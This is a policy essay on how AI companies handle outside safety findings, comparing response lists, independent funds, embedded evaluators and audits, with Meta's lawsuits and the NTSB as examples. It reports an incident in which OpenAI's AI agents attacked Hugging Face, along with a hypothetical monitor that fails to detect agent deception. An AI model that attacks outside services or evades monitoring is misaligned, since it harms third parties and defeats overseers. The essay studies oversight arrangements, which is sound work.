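In March 2026, two juries found against Meta. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties in a case about children being exposed to sexual exploitation. In August, a judge in the same case ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, according to *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'* (Gil, 2026). The other jury, in Los Angeles, found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had sued them. Meta has appealed the Los Angeles verdict, ABC News reported in July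 (*Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

Meta has since settled several other cases. In August it agreed to pay American states up to $17 billion over ten years and to change how Facebook and Instagram work for teenagers, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). It admitted no wrongdoing. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in a separate case about privacy and hate speech, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Meta says it will appeal, and *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) reports that legal experts expect a court to reduce the penalty.

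Internal research was important evidence in both March trials. JawaPos' *Kekalahan Hukum Meta Ancam Masa Depan Riset AI* (2026) describes surveys on how many teenagers had received unwanted sexual messages on Instagram, and research, which was halted, on people who cut down on Facebook. Meta's lawyers called some of this research outdated, misleading and taken out of context. Jurors don't normally publish their reasons, so it is hard to know how much the research affected either verdict.

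Internal messages can also look worse in court than they did at the time. MLex (2026) reported that a jury saw a chat in which a Meta employee wrote that he felt he was in a "tobacco company strategy meeting". He later testified that he had been trying to make his manager feel guilty enough to find engineers for a study of harmful content. If he was telling the truth, the message is evidence that he wanted more safety research, though perhaps also that Meta was reluctant to provide it.

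#### Will companies commission less research?

Some people in the industry have concluded that it is safer not to do the research, or at least not to share it. A senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not publish its user research because an earlier leak had shown how people could misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both March trials, said that internal researchers seemed to have lost the relative freedom they once had, according to Tech Defused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms*.

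AI companies may face more legal risk than Meta did. Section 230, a 1996 American law, protects websites from many lawsuits over what their users post, but legal experts told Olson that it does not cover text an AI model writes itself. An outside report can also create more legal risk for a company than an employee's concern, because it has a date, a named recipient and an author who can testify. Confidentiality clauses can keep such a report from the public, but a court may still be able to obtain it.

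There is evidence that Meta restricted research, but it doesn't clearly show that lawsuits were the cause. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta had limited internal access to a large study of harmful experiences among young Instagram users and had not disclosed the findings publicly (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*). Documents unsealed in October describe Meta turning down employees who wanted to study its effect on teenagers' health (Law360, *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*). Meta might have restricted this work to avoid lawsuits, bad press or new regulation, or to save money. Project Mercury dates from 2020, so the 2026 verdicts can't explain what happened to it.

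If verdicts discourage research, companies will probably shrink their outside programmes or move them to safer topics. OpenAI has shown little sign of this so far. It offered $5 million for research on teenagers and AI six months after the March verdicts, and let assessors into its offices two months later. But this is weak evidence, because nobody outside the company knows what it would have funded if Meta had won, and the grant winners don't have to publish embarrassing results.

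The main counterargument is that not knowing about a danger gives a company little protection. The company can be negligent if it should have known, and a decision not to investigate may itself look bad. Outsiders can also investigate. According to NYU CCS's *EVIDENCE FROM CCS RESEARCH CENTER IMPACTS LANDMARK RULING* (2026), researchers connected with New York University provided evidence in the New Mexico trial. Meta could not have prevented that by cancelling its own studies, although outsiders usually have much less data.

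Much of Meta's trouble also came from the difference between what it knew and what it said publicly. Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy, said the March verdicts had exposed a significant gap between the two. A company that publishes a finding and how it responded will have a smaller gap to explain. It can also use that record in its defence, much as Meta has argued that it spent more than a decade researching problems and making changes.

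This defence works best when the company fixed the problem. If it received a warning, refused to act and someone later died, a written reason for the refusal could help the family's lawyers more than the company. A good reason might still persuade a jury that the decision was careful, but a cautious lawyer would probably prefer not to take that risk. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* warns that any internal debate about features meant to keep people using a product can become evidence, but also says that companies now need to identify risks at the start of product development.

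The argument about discouraged research seems plausible but unproven, and it is stronger for written refusals than for research as a whole. Strauss and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that share data on how their models behave in use, similar to the protection American banks receive when they report suspicious transactions in good faith. Those bank reports are secret, however, so an exact copy of that system would inform regulators but not the public.

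Lawsuits are also an unreliable way to learn what companies did with findings. Meta and Snap settled the next Los Angeles case shortly before opening statements in November. According to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026), such settlements can keep internal documents out of public view. The public may therefore learn least about how a company handled a warning when the company most wants to settle.

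### How a company can make its answers look better

A company that publishes its answers to recommendations can choose how much to say about each. Without saying anything false, it could give each adopted recommendation a paragraph, with the outsider's name and a chart, and then write only that it "considered a range of other suggestions but did not prioritise them". OpenAI's list for gpt-oss has a milder imbalance, since it leaves out the eight refused recommendations that the reviewers had not marked as urgent.

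Counting leaves even more room. The invented company with 100 recommendations could truthfully publish very different rates:

| What the company does | Adopted | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts each recommendation once | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Also counts ten refusals where it took some small step | 70 | 100 | 70% |
| Groups its 40 refusals under ten themes | 60 | 70 | 86% |
| Counts only changes it had not already planned | 15 | 100 | 15% |

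A disclosure can misstate a finding's influence even if the company doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Staff may honestly disagree with a reviewer about whether they followed all of a recommendation or only part of it, as OpenAI and METR did over the criteria for the "High" level. But a company employee usually writes the list, so doubtful cases will tend to be decided in the company's favor.

Requiring companies to answer every recommendation would make vague refusals harder, but it could also lead them to ask for less advice. Suppose the invented company has to publish its answers starting next year. It replaces its open invitation with a narrow set of questions, receives 20 recommendations and adopts 18. Its adoption rate rises from 60% to 90%, but if staff had already planned 15 of the 18 changes, outsiders caused only three, down from 15.

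The company could also keep difficult advice out of the formal recommendations by asking for it by phone or labeling it "observations". Assessors might cooperate, because a firm that wants to be invited back has little to gain from a long public list of advice the company refused.

No AI company has had to answer every outside recommendation in public, so nobody knows how often companies would respond by asking outsiders fewer questions. The incentive to do so would be weaker if outsiders could study a released model and send in findings without an invitation, since asking fewer questions would not reduce the number of those findings. It would also be weaker for tests that a law or code already requires, though the company could still try to keep those tests narrow.

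## Which arrangements would make the use of findings visible?

A public list of a company's responses to research findings, checked by someone outside the company, would reveal the most about how the company uses them, and it would cost little. The main alternatives solve related problems. Funds that companies pay into but don't control protect the choice of research questions, and evaluators who work inside a company can see evidence that the public can't. The arrangements differ in what they make visible, who can see it, who can enforce them and what they cost.

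### A duty to answer

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has kept something like a response list for decades. It investigates plane crashes, train collisions and other accidents, and sends recommendations to those who could prevent similar ones. It can't impose them, but the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation he receives from the NTSB, say whether he will carry out all, part or none of it, and explain any refusal. The NTSB also asks airlines and manufacturers to reply, but they have no general duty to do so.

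The NTSB then judges the reply and publishes a status label. "Open—Acceptable Response" means the recipient has a satisfactory plan but hasn't finished the work. "Open—Unacceptable Response" means the NTSB disagrees with the recipient and is still trying to persuade it. A finished case might be labeled "Closed—Acceptable Action", "Closed—Acceptable Alternate Action" if the recipient solved the problem another way, or "Closed—Unacceptable Action".

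Under the NTSB's system, recipients of recommendations can't rate their own responses. In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI counted METR's request for clear criteria as implemented, while METR called it partially addressed, and readers had to find and compare two documents to see the disagreement. The NTSB's system would have shown METR's assessment beside OpenAI's response.

The NTSB has made more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and has long said that recipients accept about four in five. Some of those recipients would have made the change anyway. The labels can also take a long time to have an effect. From about 1970, the NTSB urged railways to install technology that stops a train automatically if the driver misses a signal. Congress made this compulsory on many lines only in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished the work in 2020. The public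 record did not prevent that collision, but it showed that the idea was not new.

Meta's Oversight Board is a closer comparison, because a technology company set it up voluntarily and pays for it. Its members are outside experts who review Meta's decisions about posts on its platforms. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations, though it has promised to answer each recommendation publicly, normally within 60 days. By late 2025 the Board had made more than 300 recommendations and counted roughly three-quarters of them as implemented, partly implemented or in progress.

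Meta sorts its responses to the Oversight Board's recommendations into categories such as implementing in full, implementing in part and taking no further action. Another category, "work Meta already does", indicates that the recommendation probably didn't cause the work. The Board keeps its own tally, with a separate category for cases in which Meta reports that it has carried out a recommendation, or was already doing so, but has published no proof.

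Meta has also shown that a company can publicly explain a refusal it makes for security reasons. In 2022 the Board examined cross-check, a programme that gave posts by politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. The Board recommended that Meta publicly mark some of these accounts. Meta declined and said publicly that a visible mark could make the users targets, so readers can judge that reason for themselves.

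Meta's Oversight Board can assess only the decisions it sees. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The Board later criticised the company for making the changes hastily. An AI company could likewise respond to every recommendation it received and still make its most important release decisions without seeking advice.

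Both systems also need someone to notice when an answer is missing. A 2007 US law shows what can happen otherwise. It requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on a public register, usually within a year of collecting the main data. In a 2020 *Lancet* study, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues at the University of Oxford checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them, and either on time or late for 64%. The government could seek fines of more than $10,000 a day but had not imposed any.

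Drug and device companies complied more often than universities and other sponsors, so weak enforcement doesn't always favour industry. DeVito's team could count the missing results only because sponsors must register a trial near its start. Outsiders could do the same for AI safety grants only if companies listed the projects they had funded before the results arrived. Otherwise a company could leave an awkward project off its response list, and outsiders wouldn't know that a response was due.

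### A model entry

An entry for a grant finding could fit into one paragraph. The company, the research and all the figures in this example are invented:

> The company received Finding 14 on 3 February from a university team with a $300,000 grant. When a user gave her age as 14, the chatbot offered extreme dieting advice in 31% of test conversations longer than 40 messages. Company staff, who had no earlier plan to test conversations of this length, reproduced the problem at a rate of 28% in the model then on sale. The company adopted the team's recommendations in part. It retrained the model, and the rate in the same test was 6% in the version released on 9 May. The release committee accepted this because a separate filter blocks two-thirds of the remaining failures, leaving about 2%. The company refused the team's other recommendation, a 40-message limit for teenagers, because most users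 who reached the limit in a trial opened a new conversation. It will repeat the test by 1 November. The team agrees with this account but still recommends the limit.

The sentence about earlier plans gives readers some idea of whether the finding made a difference. The company has an incentive to present itself favourably there, so an outsider should be able to check the dates. The figures from before and after the retraining come from the same test, which makes it harder to present an unrelated improvement as a response to the finding. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits, told NPR that evaluations can inform a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing before a release decision. The entry records one such cycle and the reason for stopping.

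The paragraph doesn't reveal the training method or the wording of the conversations, so it would be of limited use to a competitor or an attacker. Producing such entries would also require few staff. A company that received 300 findings a year and spent a day and a half on each entry would need about 450 working days, or roughly two full-time employees, though legal review might double that.

Enforcement is harder. A company could promise such entries in its grant agreements, which would give researchers a contract to rely on, though few would sue a funder over a missing entry. It could put the promise in its safety framework, where a state such as California could punish a breach. Without either promise, a company that skipped an entry would risk only criticism.

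### Funds that companies do not steer

Companies, governments and charities pay into the Alignment Project, a British-led fund, and UK AISI runs the selection of projects. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that £27 million is available for about 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are among the other backers.

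OpenAI's promise not to influence the fund's choice of projects is more convincing than the same promise about its own grant programme would be, because OpenAI would have to influence a British government body to break it. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI's money lets the fund support more projects that experts have already vetted. The topics, which include computational complexity theory, game theory and cryptography, also look unlike those a product team would choose.

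The fund isn't fully separate from its donors. Its expert advisory board includes Zico Kolter, who also chairs the OpenAI committee that can review the company's release decisions. His dual role could be a conflict of interest if he advised on projects that might embarrass OpenAI, but it could also be one of the few ways outside findings reach an OpenAI director. Nothing published about the fund indicates that either has happened.

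The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a smaller pool called the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors provided more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the money until the institute closed in 2025 and the Forum took over. The companies' own association now manages a fund for research on their technology. Independent reviewers may still choose the projects, but the companies are closer to the fund than before.

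Even fully independent selection of researchers would not show how companies use the results, because companies decide that after the research is done. Suppose a team supported by the Alignment Project proves that a common way of monitoring AI agents can't detect a certain type of deception. The team publishes the proof, and staff at several AI companies read it. One company changes its monitoring, another decides that the proof rests on unrealistic assumptions, and a third does nothing. All three can truthfully say they back independent research, and the public can't tell how each responded to the proof.

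A shared fund may make a research team less likely to learn what became of its work, because no company is the obvious recipient of the report. A team funded directly by a company can at least ask its contact there.

The fund's managers could fix this by asking each contributing company to report once a year on every completed project. With 60 projects, each company would write 60 short answers. Many would be some version of "not used so far", which is a reasonable answer for a paper on complexity theory. The managers could publish the answers and name any company that didn't reply. They would have little other power, since a research fund is unlikely to refuse several million pounds because a donor was late with its answers.

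### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to match the commitment. Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. An evaluator with this access could read the minutes of a release meeting and find out whether anyone had mentioned an outside report.

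Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading it. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. In their open letter, the evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses. Faculty may still do careful work, but its parent company has a lot to lose from a dispute with Anthropic.

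Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, which would remove at least the financial tie. In October it was still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report. It does not appear to have published final terms for Faculty since then.

Anthropic and OpenAI sought more control over what evaluators could publish than their public statements suggested, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic's chief executive had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Three days later, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position, at least towards some evaluators.

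Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

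Anthropic's distinction is understandable, but it lets Anthropic refuse to approve reports from new firms, which have much less power to object than established evaluators. A new firm may need its first big client, while an evaluator such as METR has a reputation that would make suppressing its report damaging to a company. A time limit on the approval right would help.

The four assessments OpenAI announced in November are the most concrete result of the pledges so far. The terms are better in some respects than those in the excerpts from OpenAI's older contracts. According to the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo Research will publish two reports, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI has added protocols on disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

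This access is still well short of an employee's. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reports. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people. METR's project is also narrower than it had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote reported by Mother Jones. METR had planned a broad survey of misaligned behaviour but will instead study one large training run.

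More importantly for outside findings, the assessors will see mostly technical material. OpenAI's list of what it may share includes model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, according to ITPro. The papers and minutes of the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends whether to release a model, are not on the list. An assessor could learn in detail how a model behaves and still not know how the group responded to a warning about it. Transluce's follow-up, planned for early 2027, is the exception because it should cover how OpenAI's own test results inform releases. OpenAI could easily extend it to outside results.

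### METR's six days at OpenAI

An earlier investigation at OpenAI shows what outsiders can and can't achieve on such terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, spent six days at the company after its agents attacked Hugging Face. They report on the visit in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment from OpenAI, but it covered the cost of running the AI models they used for the analysis, which they estimated at about $400,000 at normal prices.

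OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. The agreement excluded some related incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. Although the investigators could therefore tell the public a great deal about what had gone wrong, they could say almost nothing about what OpenAI would change. OpenAI described its response in a separate report that drew partly on the investigators' work. They did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

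OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had not removed anything important to their conclusions without an explicit note in the text. Other assessors could easily include a similar statement, so that readers know whether the visible report is roughly complete even though the redactions stay secret.

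Critics objected mainly to the scope and the time. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and invited the investigators back twice. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They could not run the internal model most involved in the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones noted. The model the investigators used most had also taken part in the attack.

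Some critics seem too harsh in concluding that the investigation wasn't independent at all. OpenAI controlled the scope, the evidence and any future invitation, but Wijk and colleagues received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, published findings that were deeply embarrassing for OpenAI, and stated the limits of their work plainly. The criticism is fair, though, if anyone cites the report as evidence that OpenAI responded well, because the investigators were never asked to examine its response.

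According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR later said a fuller investigation would need, among other things, the ability to run all the models involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews, and searches of the training data for similar incidents. These would help explain why the models misbehaved. To find out whether anyone had warned the company, investigators would also need its tickets, emails and committee papers, and the right to ask who had read them.

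### Audits of the whole company

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI with a proposal called "Frontier AI Auditing". According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the proposal had 47 co-authors and argued that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest level is roughly a short review with limited access. At the highest, auditors would check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it tried to deceive them.

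An audit of this type covers the company's practices as well as its models, so it could include how the company handles outside findings. The auditor wouldn't need to study every case. If a company received 100 outside reports in a year and left ten off its response list, an auditor who checked 20 of the reports at random against the list would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one omission. For the sampled reports, the auditor could also compare the dates in the company's tickets with its claims about what it had already planned.

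The sample would have to come from the researchers' own dated copies, because if the company supplied the reports, it could leave out the same ten reports. This is another reason to register projects at the start and to let researchers keep copies of their work.

Audits are expensive, though, and it isn't settled who would pay for them. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Ordinary companies pay their own financial auditors, which creates a conflict of interest that the law partly offsets with rules on independence and liability. AI auditing has few such rules yet, although Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The White House accord doesn't describe how its outside auditors should work.

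### Which arrangements reach fellowships and grants

Embedded evaluators and audits focus on models, so they mostly cover pre-release tests, internal use and incidents. A fellow's paper would come up only if an evaluator happened to look for it. Independent funds provide grants, but their involvement ends when the research is published. Only a response list could cover all outside work, and only if the company included research it had funded without commissioning a particular test.

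| Arrangement | What becomes visible | Who sees it | Who can enforce it | Main cost | Does it reach fellowships and grants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response list written by the company | The company's answer and reasons | The public | Nobody, unless a contract, safety framework or law requires it | A few staff | Yes, if the company includes them |
| Response list with an outside verdict, as at the NTSB | The answer, and whether an outsider finds it acceptable | The public | Usually nobody can force a change, but the verdict stays on record | An independent body with its own staff | Yes, if the rules include them |
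| Independent research fund | The projects and, usually, their findings | The public | The fund's managers, for the selection only | Millions of pounds in grants | Grants, but not what companies do with the results |
| Embedded evaluators | Evidence from inside the company, possibly including decisions | The evaluators; the public after redactions | The parties, under their contract | Months of skilled work and a risk of leaks | Only if the scope includes them |
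| Investigation after an incident | What happened, within an agreed scope | The investigators; the public after redactions | The parties, under their contract | Days or weeks of work, plus computing | Hardly ever |
| Audit | Whether the company follows its own rules | The auditor, and perhaps the board or public | A regulator, if a law requires the audit | High, and unsettled | Only if the company's rules cover them |

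Demanding an entry for every paper by every fellow would be unreasonable. A company could limit the duty to findings that concern a product it sells or a safeguard it uses, and that the researcher has sent to a published address. A fellow who discovered that a safeguard in ChatGPT fails one time in five would then get an answer, while one who wrote about the mathematics of learning would not, and probably wouldn't expect one. For other projects, a public list with the title, the funding and a link to the results would be enough.

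A list of this kind would also make the internal arrangements more useful. Evaluators who arrive for six weeks have little time to search for old warnings, but with a list of answers they could choose three doubtful ones and ask to see the records.

### The companies' objections

Companies worry most about trade secrets, which evaluators could carry to a competitor. The people who spoke to Reuters said that company staff could watch the evaluators at work, and that evaluators embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time. Either precaution would reduce the risk, but employees may speak less freely in front of an observer. Experienced evaluators are also so scarce that exclusive contracts could leave some companies without a good one.

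Reuters' sources said that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property. This conflict between disclosure and secrecy is smaller for decisions about outside findings than for technical evaluations. The fact that a company received a warning is rarely crucial intellectual property, and an evaluator doesn't have to describe how the model works to report that a committee discussed the warning and overruled it.

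Companies also want time to repair a weakness before anyone publishes it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that this is among the seven principles OpenAI proposed for outside assessors in September. Security researchers accept similar delays, and a response list could easily allow for them by showing that a finding exists, when it arrived and when the full entry is due. The due date is essential because, without one, a company can withhold the finding indefinitely by saying the weakness is not yet fixed.

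Some evaluators also worry that strict terms will make companies stop inviting them. Wijk and colleagues let this concern influence some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their findings. METR made similar concessions in its risk report on four companies earlier in the year. It offered the companies a "silent exit option", set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not consider especially relevant. METR still considered the exercise a success, but it wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose next time.

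These concessions may be sensible while companies can refuse to take part. They are also a good argument for legal duties, because a company can't withdraw from an assessment that the law requires, so the assessor has less reason to be tactful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach for the state, and said that legal protection for outside evaluators and whistleblowers could bring out information that companies would not disclose.

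Protection for employees may matter as much as access for outsiders. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account and said that close collaboration with outside safety organisations remained a core part of its work. The public can't tell who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from interviews, however many they conduct, and will depend more on written records, which OpenAI has so far shared mainly for technical questions.
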